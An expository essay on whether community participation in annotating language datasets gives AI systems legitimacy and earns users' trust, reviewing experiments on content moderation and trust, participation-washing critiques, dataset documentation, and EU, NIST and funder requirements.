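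The paper argues that annotators can acquire authority, but it raises two difficulties. First, "authority" seems a grand word for people comparing answers on a screen. Second, developers nearly always ask annotators to judge a quality such as harmfulness, which sounds like a request for evidence rather than a decision. Different wording can change this. An annotator who is asked "Is this post hateful?" gives a judgement, while one who is asked "Should the platform remove it?" comes closer to making a decision.

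Even then, annotators would need to know what they were deciding, including which systems would use their labels. Three annotators are also too few to show what their community thinks, let alone to make decisions on its behalf. Annotation for most datasets is therefore better understood as evidence than as a community's decision.

#### Whether input without power counts

Birhane and colleagues quote a 1969 essay by Sherry Arnstein, who studied citizen participation in public planning. Arnstein called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Such participation lets those in charge say they considered every side while only some sides benefit.

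Whether participation gives people reason to accept a system depends on whether they had a real chance of changing the decision, even if they didn't get their way. Losing an election, for example, doesn't make the winner illegitimate. A company that asks residents about its rules after it has finished the filter gives them no such chance.

Consultation lies in between. Tattle's contributors could not overrule MLCommons, the consortium that had commissioned their test prompts, but their objections led Tattle to add prompts about facts that are illegal to reveal in India. This change is a reason to think better of the dataset, but a weaker reason for an Indian user to accept MLCommons' authority over what counts as a safe answer, because the contributors had no share in that authority.

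Private ownership is another obstacle. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by private companies cannot substitute for democratic politics on matters of serious public concern. Abiri makes a similar point about the Oversight Board, which reviewed Meta's decision on the Knin cartoon. The Board's published reasons can make moderation less arbitrary, but they don't justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

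### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn that developers may use participation to make a project look fairer or more democratic than it is. They call this "participation-washing" and separate three kinds of involvement:

| Kind | What happens | Example for a Hausa filter |
|---|---|---|
| Work | People's labour or data improves the system, often without their consent or any pay | Users report posts, and the company trains the filter on the reports |
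| Consultation | Developers ask for views in short, one-off exercises | Residents attend two workshops on the draft rules |
| Justice | Developers and affected people work together over the long term, for mutual benefit | Residents and developers run the filter jointly for years |

Most annotation counts as work by this standard, even when the annotators are well-paid native speakers. A company that advertises its Hausa annotators as proof of community support is presenting work as if it were closer to justice.

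Consultation can also become a formality. Sloane and colleagues give the example of cities that require developers to hold workshops before they can get planning permission. The experts may then ignore what participants say.

Their other main objection is that participation is hard to scale. It happens in one place with particular people, while technology companies make money by taking a product to new places at little extra cost. If a company consults residents of Kano and then releases its filter in Niger, the Hausa speakers there have had no say. Consulting them properly would cost more, which would remove part of the reason for expanding.

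Colonial history gives some reason to distrust claims of participation. Birhane and colleagues describe how British colonial governments in Africa in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs and presented this as local participation. They see a milder risk for Masakhane, the African translation community: companies that use its freely shared data could come to seem the legitimate authorities on African languages.

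#### Replies to the critique

Defenders of participation can accept most of this, and the critics want better participation rather than none. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking people for consent, paying them, fitting each consultation to its setting and keeping a public database of failed participation projects. Gilman's *Democratizing AI* reviews evidence from fields such as anti-poverty programmes and environmental policy, and concludes that participation adds legitimacy because people trust processes they understand and influence. But participation can backfire when organisers design it badly.

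Birhane and colleagues also describe projects in which participants had real power. Masakhane's members could object to or veto decisions. In 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days for Te Hiku. Birhane and colleagues count the refusal to share this data with companies as a form of participation. These cases suggest testing other projects by asking whether participants could have stopped them or only improved them.

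*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes making participants' influence visible through a "Participation Ledger", a record that links what people contributed to the changes that followed. If Kano residents asked for a category for coded election threats, anyone could look up whether the developers had added it. This would make it harder to ignore people quietly, though someone would still need the power to act on what the record showed. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) looks instead at "brokers", who bring developers and participants together and have to manage the differences in power between them.

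These remedies take money and time. *The urban right to AI* (2026) notes that many participatory projects depend on training, translation and sustained pay, without which only people with time and expertise may be able to join. Organisations can also accept some suggestions while keeping control of the agenda.

A consultation can be useful even if it gives participants no power. If residents tell a company that its filter removes harmless greetings and the company fixes this, users are better off. The company can fairly claim that the filter is better, but not that the community authorised it. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) points out that organisers have different aims, including learning from participants and sharing power with them. Organisers who aim only to learn do nothing wrong by making the final decision themselves, provided they are open about this.

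### Juries, experts and algorithms

Experiments can test whether people accept a system more readily when others like them took part. The experiments closest to language annotation are about social media moderation.

For *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) surveyed 93 Facebook users in the United States. They showed each user four contentious posts, each with a randomly chosen decision to remove it or leave it up. They attributed one decision each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of Facebook users. Participants then answered five questions on topics such as trust and fairness, and their combined answers gave a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

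The team expected the jury to do best because juries are independent and democratic. Instead, expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. Stanford HAI's *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022), a summary for policymakers, adds that experts also scored one point higher than contractors, but that this difference was not statistically significant.

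Participants worried that jurors would impose their own opinions or that nobody would vet them properly. About half chose the algorithm as the most impartial process, but a third chose it as the least trustworthy, so impartiality was evidently not enough to win acceptance.

Agreement with the decision mattered more than any of this. Participants had rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that each post should be removed. Each step towards the decision they saw added about 1.9 points, as much as replacing an algorithm with an expert panel, and moving across the whole scale added about 7.4. No process clearly reduced the effect of disagreement, although a legitimate process is supposed to.

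In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans to imagine panels deciding whether online content was harmfully misleading, and to suppose that they disagreed with the panel's decision. Each person rated 20 panels on a seven-point scale. The basic lay juries had three members, who had passed no test and did not discuss the content. The improved juries had 30 members, who had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning and discussed the content.

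| Who decides | Basic version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject | 4.17 | 4.33 (with discussion) |
| Politically balanced lay jury | 3.61 | 4.15 |
| Nationally representative lay jury | 3.45 | 4.21 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 | – |
| Head of the social media company | 2.79 | – |
| Coin flip | 2.78 | – |

The improved lay juries scored as high as experts who had not discussed the content. Experts who had discussed it scored slightly higher, but when people chose between pairs of panels, they picked the improved lay juries just as often. Increasing a jury from 3 members to 30 helped, but increasing it to 3,000 didn't help further. Three randomly chosen users of the platform scored only 3.15, so being an ordinary user added little to a panel's score by itself.

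Republicans preferred the best lay juries to the best expert panels, Democrats preferred the experts, and independents rated them about equally. A platform would therefore find it hard to satisfy everyone with one kind of panel.

These results suggest that the usual three annotators will not give an annotation project much legitimacy with the public, even if they are typical of it. Training more people and letting them discuss difficult cases might help. But both experiments tested who should apply the rules, not whether people are more accepting when users help write them. Neither included a panel of people whom a post attacked. Both drew participants from the general American public, and only 3% of those in the smaller study were Black, so it provides little evidence of how speakers of African American English would regard a jury of fellow speakers.

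People may also find a decision easier to accept when they can see the experiences behind it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about experiences relevant to a policy, and a display shows these experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display increased perceived legitimacy, although every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. An annotation project could try something similar by publishing annotators' reasons along with their labels.

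### Involvement against effectiveness

If people value participation, they should be willing to give something up for it. König and colleagues tested this in two studies in Germany, which recruited about 600 and 2,661 people. One study covered an algorithm that predicted burglaries, and the other also covered an algorithm that predicted skin cancer. In each of ten rounds, participants chose between two versions of an algorithm or no algorithm. The versions differed in cost, transparency, the share of burglaries or cancers they caught, and stakeholder involvement in the design.

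Participants were more likely to choose an algorithm if stakeholders had been involved, but effectiveness mattered much more. They were willing to give up transparency for an algorithm that caught roughly four to six more burglaries or cancers in every hundred. Involvement mattered somewhat less than transparency, so a smaller improvement would probably have outweighed it.

Whether stakeholders gave their opinions or their consent made no clear difference to perceived legitimacy. Arnstein and Sloane treat the distinction between opinion and consent as one between being heard and having power. If the public doesn't distinguish between them, a company or government that wants acceptance has little incentive to offer more than consultation. But the finding is only about perceptions, so it doesn't show that consent is worth no more than an opinion.

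The study also described effectiveness in a way that probably made it more appealing. Participants learned how many burglaries an algorithm caught but not how often it sent police to the wrong streets. An algorithm can catch more burglaries by flagging more places, and the people who live there bear the burden of the extra policing. Stakeholder involvement is supposed to protect these people, but the comparison left out the effects on them.

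König and colleagues recognise that people harmed by an algorithm might choose differently. Their participants represented the German public, most of whom have little reason to expect extra police attention. Hausa speakers whose harmless posts are repeatedly removed by a filter might care much more about who wrote the rules. They might also care even more about effectiveness, since a filter that understood Hausa would solve their immediate problem.

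### Evidence from constitution drafting

Governments now routinely invite the public to comment on new constitutions, mainly to make them legitimate, although the comments rarely change the text much. In *A Fair Process Matters*, Hirschl and Hudson (2024) tested whether such participation increases support, using two online experiments covering Australia, Canada, Ireland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

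In one experiment, 1,150 people read five articles of an imaginary constitution, on subjects such as the right to life and term limits. Some voted on how each article should change. In a second survey, they saw revisions that followed all their votes, went against all of them or were random. Neither those who won every vote nor those who lost every vote differed clearly from non-voters in their support for the constitution.

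This may partly be because participants forgot how they had voted. Those who got everything they asked for were, if anything, slightly less likely than non-voters to say the text included their views. People in a real constitutional debate would probably remember what they had wanted.

In the other experiment, 1,299 people completed both surveys about a full draft constitution. Giving some of them the chance to comment on it, or requiring them to, had no overall effect on their support. Others didn't comment but read that tens of thousands of citizens had, and that the drafters had considered the comments carefully. Among respondents who spent at least ten minutes on the second survey, this description raised support by about half a point on a ten-point scale, although the text did not change in response to any comments. An organisation might gain acceptance by describing a consultation that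 had no influence, which is what critics of participation-washing fear.

However, that result is fragile. It comes from 467 people, and in the full country samples the effect was close to statistical significance only in the United Kingdom. A similar description had no effect in the experiment with five articles. People who both commented and read about the fair process also showed no clear increase in support, although they were the group most like real participants.

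Studies of real constitutions are also divided. Hirschl and Hudson cite research in Uganda that found no increase in perceived legitimacy among people who took part in the drafting. In Tunisia, participants were more supportive than other citizens, but people who already liked the process may have been more likely to join it. Acceptance can also develop without participation. Japan's 1946 constitution and West Germany's 1949 Basic Law now have wide support, although the public had no part in making them and foreign officials were heavily involved.

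## Trust and trustworthiness: what participation changes

A trader in Kano might accept that an elected council had every right to set a filter's rules, but still not trust the filter and look out for threats herself because it keeps missing them.

People's trust in a system can differ from its trustworthiness, which is whether it deserves that trust. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), a study of questionnaires about trust in AI, describes over-reliance, where people trust a system more than it deserves, and under-reliance, where they trust it less. Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches the system's trustworthiness.

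Trust can also match trustworthiness by luck. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains that philosophers distinguish trust at the right level from trust based on good evidence. Suppose the trader relies on an excellent filter because of a false rumour that a professor checks every post. She trusts it the right amount, but she would have trusted a terrible filter just as much. Her trust is well placed only if it matches how trustworthy the filter is and she has reasons that would have made her trust a worse filter less.

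### The filter, the company and the person in between

The trader might trust the filter, the company that makes it, or a local intermediary, such as a radio presenter who recruited the annotators and vouches for the project. She can trust any one of these without trusting the others.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a filter. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) points out that on many accounts trust depends on motives, so I trust you partly because I believe you take my interests into account. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports broad agreement that people rely on artefacts as they do on other people, but not that people trust artefacts. Whether we call it trust or reliance, the trader needs to know how often the filter makes mistakes. To rely on the company, she also needs to know what it will do when its interests conflict with hers, and she can learn little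 about that from careful annotation.

Intermediaries matter most when people have no way to judge a dataset's makers. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), which describes a speech dataset for Kenyan languages, reports that many contributors were uneasy about giving their phone and identity numbers. They were sceptical about the project's intentions, and many expected cash as soon as they finished recording. The team recruited through "mobilizers", often respected local figures, and credits them with helping to build trust, along with government partners, clear explanations at the start and WhatsApp groups for support. Contributors could take part because they trusted the mobilizer, even if they knew nothing about the researchers. If the researchers later misused the recordings, the mobilizer would lose standing for someone else's decision.

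### Three routes from participation to trust

Participation could increase trust for three reasons, each of which needs its own evidence. It may make the system work better, people may see that others like them took part, or participants may trust the system because they know how it was made.

If participation builds trust by improving performance, local annotators must first reduce errors, and users must then notice and rely on the system more. A fair test would be to train two systems, one on local annotators' labels and one on other annotators' labels, and let people use them without knowing who labelled the data. Users may notice only some of the improvement, since they can't see a threat that a filter has removed.

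Users notice failures. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of bias in speech recognition, asked people what they do when a system fails to understand them. The options included repeating themselves, changing how they speak, doing the task by hand and giving up on the technology. Asking people what they do is a more informative measure of trust than asking whether they find a system trustworthy.

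To test whether users trust a system more when they learn that people like them annotated its data, researchers would keep the system the same and vary only what they tell users about the annotators. Any extra trust would then come from that information alone, and users would presumably extend it to a bad system as readily as to a good one.

Knowledge gained by taking part is harder to study, because people who join a project may already trust its makers more than others do. Researchers would need to compare participants with similar people who had not yet had a chance to join. They should also expect some participants to lose trust, since an annotator who labels posts in a rush or never receives promised credit learns a good reason to trust the makers less. A dataset may have only a few annotators per language, so the wider public can learn what those annotators know only if they tell others.

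### Good labels and a biased system

*Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) reports the most direct experiment on annotation and trust. In an online study, Chen and Sundar showed 430 people a mock system that supposedly recognised emotions in photographs of faces. They told participants that more than 500 volunteers had labelled nearly 10,000 images to train it.

Participants then saw a sample of the labelled images. Half of them saw only correct labels. The others saw labels that were no more accurate than chance, with half the happy faces labelled "sad" and half the sad faces labelled "happy". Next, a third of the participants saw the system classify two white and two Black faces correctly. Another third saw it classify both white faces correctly and both Black faces incorrectly, and the rest saw no results.

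The researchers measured three kinds of trust on scales from 1 to 7. Cognitive trust is a belief that the system is competent and reliable, affective trust is an emotional bond with it, and behavioural trust is a willingness to act on its judgements. For participants who watched a crowd worker do the labelling, the table shows how many points good labelling added to each kind of trust by making the training data seem more credible.

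| Kind of trust | No results shown | Unbiased results | Biased results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 1.35 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Affective | 1.60 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| Behavioural | 2.32 | 1.78 | 1.39 |

Chen and Sundar's abstract says that good labelling raised trust except when the system showed bias, but the exception applies only to cognitive trust. Participants who had seen good labels were still more willing to act on the biased system's judgements and felt more warmly towards it. Chen and Sundar worry that this is over-reliance.

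It may be, because even two errors are strong evidence. If a system read 95% of Black faces correctly, it would misread two chosen at random only once in 400 times. But about 80% of the participants were white, and they had seen the system read white faces perfectly. A white participant could reasonably think the system was unfair and still expect it to read their own face correctly. Only about 33 participants were Black, and roughly 11 of them would have seen the biased results. That is too few to show how the people it misread would respond.

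The measures may also explain some of the contrast. After dropping questions that did not fit together statistically, the researchers measured cognitive trust only by whether people rejected negative statements about the system. People may agree that a system is suspect and still say they would use it. Behavioural trust was low overall, averaging 3.06, so good labelling mostly reduced people's reluctance rather than making them enthusiastic.

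The experiment also tested whether taking part makes a difference. Some participants watched a video of a crowd worker labelling, some saw a labelling feature they could not use, and 217 labelled images themselves. None of these conditions clearly changed the effect of good labelling on trust. But those who took part labelled only three faces, which is much less involvement than months of annotation or a say in the rules. They also saw plainly whether the rest of the labels were right, and Chen and Sundar suggest that this is why it made no clear difference who did the labelling. Labels for hate speech are much harder to check at a glance, so users may give more weight to who produced them.

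### Who the labellers were

In their other experiment, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), Chen and Sundar tested whether information about the labellers could increase trust in an AI system. The 597 participants saw cards describing the racial make-up of the training images and of the labellers before they saw the system at work.

People who saw diversity in either the images or the labellers expected the system to be fairer, and those who expected more fairness tended to trust it more. The researchers attribute this to a mental shortcut, the assumption that a system made by a mixed group will treat a mixed public fairly.

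In Chen's dissertation experiment, as summarised in Chen and Sundar's 2023 paper, people who expected the system to be fair trusted it more even when they met biased results. The bias may still have lowered everyone's trust while leaving it higher among those who had expected fairness.

In the same experiment, the researchers invited some participants to give feedback, a small form of participation. The invitation made them feel more in control, which was associated with greater behavioural trust. However, Chen said in Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust* that the option did not significantly change behavioural trust when the system was biased, the case in which the researchers had most expected it to help. When the system was unbiased, the request for feedback lowered people's intention to use the system, especially among white participants,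 who took the request as a sign that the system was less useful.

Both experiments tested image systems, not language systems. A person can tell at once whether a smiling face has the right label, but an official in Abuja who doesn't speak Hausa can't check a Hausa filter that way. The official has to rely on what the company says about its annotators, so a diversity card might influence the official even more than it influenced the participants.

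### When a true statement wins too much trust

Suppose a company truthfully advertises that people from Kano labelled its data, but it hired them in a hurry and paid them by the post, and they mislabelled a third of the posts. The diversity experiment suggests that the advertisement could still make people expect a fair filter.

A statement that a filter was made with annotators from Kano gives people a good reason to trust it only if the statement is true of good filters more often than bad ones. Suppose that ten companies each sell a Hausa filter, and that five of the filters are good and five are bad. If four of the good filters and four of the bad ones were made with annotators from Kano, a filter that carries the statement has a 50% chance of being good, the same as any other. If four good filters but only one bad one were made that way, the chance is 80%, and the statement is useful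 evidence.

Local annotators catch insults and threats that others miss, so a company's statement that it employs them is probably some evidence that its filter is good. The statement would become weaker evidence if people automatically trusted any company that made it, because companies with poor filters would have a reason to hire a few local annotators and advertise the fact. Cunningham, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Data Equity*, discuss a related practice called "diversity-washing", in which efforts to make data more representative hide who holds power or bypass a community's consent.

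Companies also cannot expect users to find the problem by inspecting the data. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Sundar and a colleague ran three experiments with 769 people in total. Some participants saw training images in which the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most people noticed nothing wrong until the system made biased mistakes. Black participants were more likely to notice the bias, particularly when the sad faces were Black.

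A simple statement about diversity can therefore raise people's trust, but they mostly do not understand the data that would let them check the statement. The people best at spotting a problem may be those whom the data portrays badly, which is a good reason to have them inspect the data before release.

### Evidence from disabled and deaf people

Research on language is mixed on whether people recognise and value their own group's work. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) had 110 disabled people mark phrases that demeaned disabled characters in short stories, explain the problem and suggest a correction. The team merged the participants' answers into one set of annotations for each of seven stories, and GPT-4o produced another set.

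More than 100 other disabled people then judged both sets, believing that an AI had written both. They agreed with the two sets equally often, about 72% of the time. But 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's annotations, 23.4% preferred the disabled annotators', and the rest had no preference. The judges liked the model's clear and consistent style, though many valued the emotional depth and cultural knowledge in the human version.

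On this task, in-group annotation did not improve the result in a way most readers noticed. If disabled readers do trust it more in practice, it may be because they know disabled people wrote it. But the comparison put the annotators at a disadvantage. The team told them to sound like a spell checker and leave out personal examples, then used GPT-4o to help combine several people's answers. Readers complained that some corrections didn't fit the explanations, which could easily happen when the two came from different annotators. Readers were also choosing a favourite, and they might prefer one annotator's style without being more willing to rely on what that annotator wrote.

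Deaf people's views of sign language technology suggest that it also matters who makes it. *Nothing about us without us* (Atwell, Imai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 42 people in several parts of the world, of whom 21 were deaf, 12 hard of hearing and 9 hearing. From a list of concerns, 28 people chose "few deaf people leading or contributing" and 28 chose hearing people making money from the technology. Of the 33 deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents, 21 said people should develop such systems, one said they should not, and 11 gave another answer, often with conditions. One respondent wrote, "if Deaf researchers are involved at each step, I will say yes."

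Yet when respondents described their concerns in their own words, 12 raised doubts about accuracy and only three raised the dominance of hearing researchers. The ready-made list came from earlier research on deaf people's concerns in the United States, and it may have prompted people to choose problems they would not otherwise have mentioned. Or they may have found bad translations easier to describe than an imbalance of power. Either way, deaf involvement would probably not be enough to make people trust a system that translates badly.

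Distrust can also spread from one product to another. One respondent had never used sign language technology but distrusted all of it because automatic captions were so inaccurate. Other companies' products could therefore make people distrust a project run by deaf people before they have tried it.

### What practitioners believe

Many people who work on language data expect participation to build trust. Cunningham and colleagues surveyed 47 practitioners in the United States and held one focus group with five of them. One participant, a doctoral researcher, said that "co-annotation", in which community members label, correct and validate data alongside practitioners, would improve the data and build users' trust. This is an informed opinion, but the study did not measure users' trust.

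The survey results concern community involvement in making datasets rather than trust. About 60% of respondents had considered involving people from varied backgrounds, and 84% thought that bringing outside communities into annotation was at least fairly feasible. About 40% thought that outside annotators would struggle to understand what the data was for. If they are right, taking part would not by itself teach annotators enough to judge the system. For example, someone who labels Hausa posts without knowing that the labels will train a filter learns very little about whether to trust that filter.

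Guides to good practice often say that involving local experts and people with lived experience early increases trust. Petti, Claus and colleagues say this in *COACT*, a set of recommendations for developing language technology with communities, but they rely on earlier literature rather than their own measurements. They also warn that projects often deal with intermediaries instead of the people most affected. A project may therefore gain the trust of a village head or a charity director and mistake it for the trust of everyone they speak for.

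### The missing field study

No published study appears to have measured speakers' trust in a language system before and after they helped to make it. Accounts such as *AfriVoices-KE* describe how organisers won enough trust for people to take part, so trust came before participation. They don't show whether contributors later trusted the speech recognition systems that developers might build from their recordings.

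Some projects could collect this evidence without much extra work. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) describes how researchers worked with a university and a local group in Peru to collect about 70 hours of speech. Contributors received certificates and vouchers. The last phase of the project included an impact assessment. A few questions about trust, asked at the start and again in that assessment, would have provided a before-and-after comparison.

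The timing of trust surveys matters less when researchers can assign people at random. Fulay ran an experiment on collective decisions that raised perceived legitimacy, and asked about trust in the process only in a survey afterward. Researchers can use such a survey to compare randomly assigned groups, but not to see how any one person's trust changed. A language project with more volunteers than places could draw lots for who takes part now and who waits six months, then survey both groups.

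An evaluation of participation should also measure whether people trust the system when they should. Suppose a contributor checks 20 of a filter's decisions, half of them wrong. Before taking part, she accepts nine of the right decisions and eight of the wrong ones. Afterwards, she accepts nine of the right ones and four of the wrong ones. Her trust has fallen from 17 decisions to 13, but only because she accepts fewer wrong ones. A survey that measured only how much she trusted the filter would make this improvement look like a failure.

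### What documentation can do

Dataset documentation records who collected and labelled the data, how they did it, and what the data is suitable for. The CrowdWorkSheets framework focuses on annotation. Documentation can support well-placed trust if it includes facts that would lead readers to trust a bad system less.

| What the company publishes | What the trader can learn | What she still doesn't know |
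|---|---|---|
| "People from Kano labelled our data" | Some annotators probably knew local usage | How well they worked |
| Annotators' number, language varieties, training and pay, and their agreement on flagged posts | Whether they had the knowledge and time to label carefully | How often the finished filter is wrong |
| Error rates on random posts from several regions | How often it misjudges posts like hers | Whether anyone will fix the errors |
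| Residents' requests and what the company did about each | Whether participation changed anything | Whether the company will keep listening |

The first row is the easiest to advertise and the least informative. If the company publishes only that row, readers will have to guess the rest, and the diversity experiment suggests that their guesses will favor the company.

A company could also show users some of the labelled posts. According to Penn State, Chen considers it ethically important for companies to let users see how people labelled the training data. If annotators mislabelled a third of the posts, ten chosen at random would include at least one mistake more than 98% of the time, and a reader who knew Hausa might spot it. But a company that picked the examples itself could always find ten that were labelled correctly. Chen and Sundar doubt that showing examples would work for hate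 speech, because people disagree about what it is. A user could still learn from the examples whether the annotators' idea of hate speech was close to her own.

Researchers sometimes add a positionality statement, which describes their background and how it may have influenced the work. Atwell and colleagues state that they are all hearing, though they have studied sign languages and worked with deaf researchers. This is relevant because many respondents in their study objected to hearing people leading the field. Readers also learn that hearing researchers grouped deaf people's comments, and that a deaf team might have grouped them differently.

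Such a statement doesn't correct the problem it admits, and readers may take candour as a sign of good work, just as they take diversity as a sign of fairness. It is most useful when it gives details readers can act on. Atwell and colleagues also disclose that their survey was in writing instead of sign language, which may have affected how well people understood it. Petti and colleagues say that they searched only for publications in English. Readers can tell from these details whose views are likely to be missing.

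Detailed documentation can also expose annotators. If only three people labelled hate speech in a small language, their ages, home towns and ethnic groups could identify them. Someone whose posts they had flagged might want to find them. A project can reduce the risk by publishing only broad categories and asking annotators what it may publish.

Few users will read any of this, but they may not need to if someone they trust does. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) reviews research from two AI ethics conferences, including work that considers trust in institutions and oversight by third parties as well as the system itself. A journalist in Kano could read the company's error rates, test the filter on a few hundred local posts and report the results on the radio. Listeners would still rely on an intermediary, but one who had checked the filter and was free to say if it didn't work.

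## What laws, standards and funders ask for

The journalist in Kano can report a company's error rates only if the company publishes them or lets outsiders test its filter, and it may do neither unless someone requires it. Laws, standards and funders make three different demands about language data:

- Suitability: the data must fit the place and people that the system serves.
- Documentation: the developer must record how people collected and labelled the data.
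- Participation: affected people must have a say in the work.

A developer can meet the demands for suitability and documentation without consulting anyone affected.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and migration. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Developers must manage their data, including its annotation and labelling, in ways that suit the system's purpose. The data must be representative enough and as free of errors as possible. Where the purpose requires it, the data must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. The Act separately requires developers to describe their labelling procedures in the system's technical documentation.

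Suppose a company in Vienna sells software that scores recorded job interviews. It buys recordings of Austrian applicants, including people who speak German with Turkish or Serbian accents. It hires trained linguists from Vienna to label the answers, publishes their guidelines and how often they agreed, and measures error rates for each accent. This meets much of Article 10, although the company never asks applicants for their views. Applicants might have said that the score for "clear communication" penalises people who pause to find a word in their second language. The company could discover that in its own bias tests. But applicants might also have said that they want a person to review every rejection, and no test of the data would reveal that.

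Article 95 of the EU AI Act covers voluntary codes of conduct, which may include "the promotion of stakeholders' participation" in design, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A recital, which explains the law but imposes no duties, lists businesses, civil society organisations, academics, trade unions and consumer groups as examples of stakeholders, in the version published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A company could follow such a code by consulting a university and a trade association, without consulting people affected by its system, such as job applicants.

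Article 10 does not bind anyone yet. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), less than a week before the high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, like the interview software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Developers of most stand-alone systems will then assess their own compliance, though national authorities can investigate and fine them.

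The Act covers any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. But moderating social media posts is not on its high-risk list, so the Act would do little for the trader in Kano even if she lived in the EU.

### The American framework and an African licence

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers participation in more detail, but its framework is voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends that organisations collect outsiders' feedback on a system's effects and use it in the design. It also recommends letting affected communities report problems and appeal against a system's decisions, and an appeal would help the trader more than anything in Article 10.

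NIST asks organisations assessing a system to consult users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Each organisation decides how much risk is tolerable, even when other people bear it. A company willing to tolerate the removal of harmless Hausa posts can follow the framework without consulting Hausa speakers. While NIST was drafting the framework, the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, objected to giving affected people a merely "consultative" role, but the final version still gives them only that role.

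These provisions may change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. This instruction is more likely to affect the framework's section on diverse teams than its provisions on outside feedback, which don't use those terms. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI (Super Intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

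The Nwulite Obodo licence for African datasets works by contract instead. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) Solution* describes the licence's principles as recognition, ownership and benefit-sharing. The licence can make a foreign company negotiate with the dataset's provider, but it applies only once a dataset exists, which is too late to give speakers a say in the labels.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires on participation | Who checks |
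|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Developers of high-risk systems sold in the EU, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing | Mostly the developer, then national authorities |
| AI Act, Article 95 | Only companies that adopt a code | Whatever the code promises | The company, using the code's own measures |
| NIST framework | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it | Nothing, though it recommends feedback, consultation and appeals | The organisation itself |
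| Nwulite Obodo licence | Anyone who uses data released under it | A benefit agreed with the provider, for users in rich countries | The dataset's provider |

### What LINGUA Africa required

Funders can set conditions before anyone labels anything. LINGUA Africa is a grant programme run by Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, the Gates Foundation, Google.org and the Masakhane African Languages Hub. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* reports that its launch announcement described a focus on "community-governed language infrastructure". The conditions in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, which closed in June 2026, were weaker than that:

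| Subject | Condition in the call |
|---|---|
| Local leadership | Organisations outside Africa could apply if they showed meaningful partnership with African ones "where relevant" |
| Community engagement | A priority in choosing projects, but not a requirement |
| Open release | Projects "expected" to contribute openly licensed, documented resources |
| Annotators' pay | None |
| Ownership of the data | None |

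The Masakhane African Languages Hub chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications, or about 3%. With so much competition, a proposal that ignored community engagement probably had little chance. But applicants competed on what they promised, and the call included no way to check whether they kept those promises. Individual grant agreements may add stricter terms.

The 26 projects cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. According to Microsoft's list, 21 of the lead organisations are in African countries, three are in the United States, one is in France and one is in the United Arab Emirates. The call did not require lead organisations to be African.

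A funder cannot tell from an organisation's location whether speakers of a language are in charge of a project on it. A Kenyan organisation leads a project on Tonga, Tjwao and Doma, languages of southern Africa, and another based in Kenya leads one on Chichewa and Tumbuka for farmers in Malawi. An organisation in France may employ people who grew up speaking the Cameroonian languages it works on. HausaNLP, a Nigerian group, has a project on speech recognition for four Hausa dialects, including Kano's. To know how much say speakers have in any of these projects, a funder would have to ask who chose the task and who can change it.

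The budgets also limit how much annotation a project can pay for. The call suggested up to $50,000 in cash for a dataset, compared with $250,000 for putting a tool to use. At the $13.50 an hour that Tattle paid its contributors in India, $50,000 would buy about 3,700 hours of work, or 740 hours per language for a project in five languages, with nothing left for staff or equipment. Some awards consist only of computing credits, which can't be used to pay annotators.

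### What other funders require

Another Masakhane Hub call, which closed in January 2026, accepted only organisations with "an African base or presence", according to ITWeb Africa's *Masakhane initiative to tackle Africa's digital language gap*. A foreign charity with an office in Nairobi could presumably meet that condition. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026) lists the British foreign ministry (FCDO) and Canada's International Development Research Centre as public funders of the call, alongside the philanthropic funders Google.org and the Gates Foundation.

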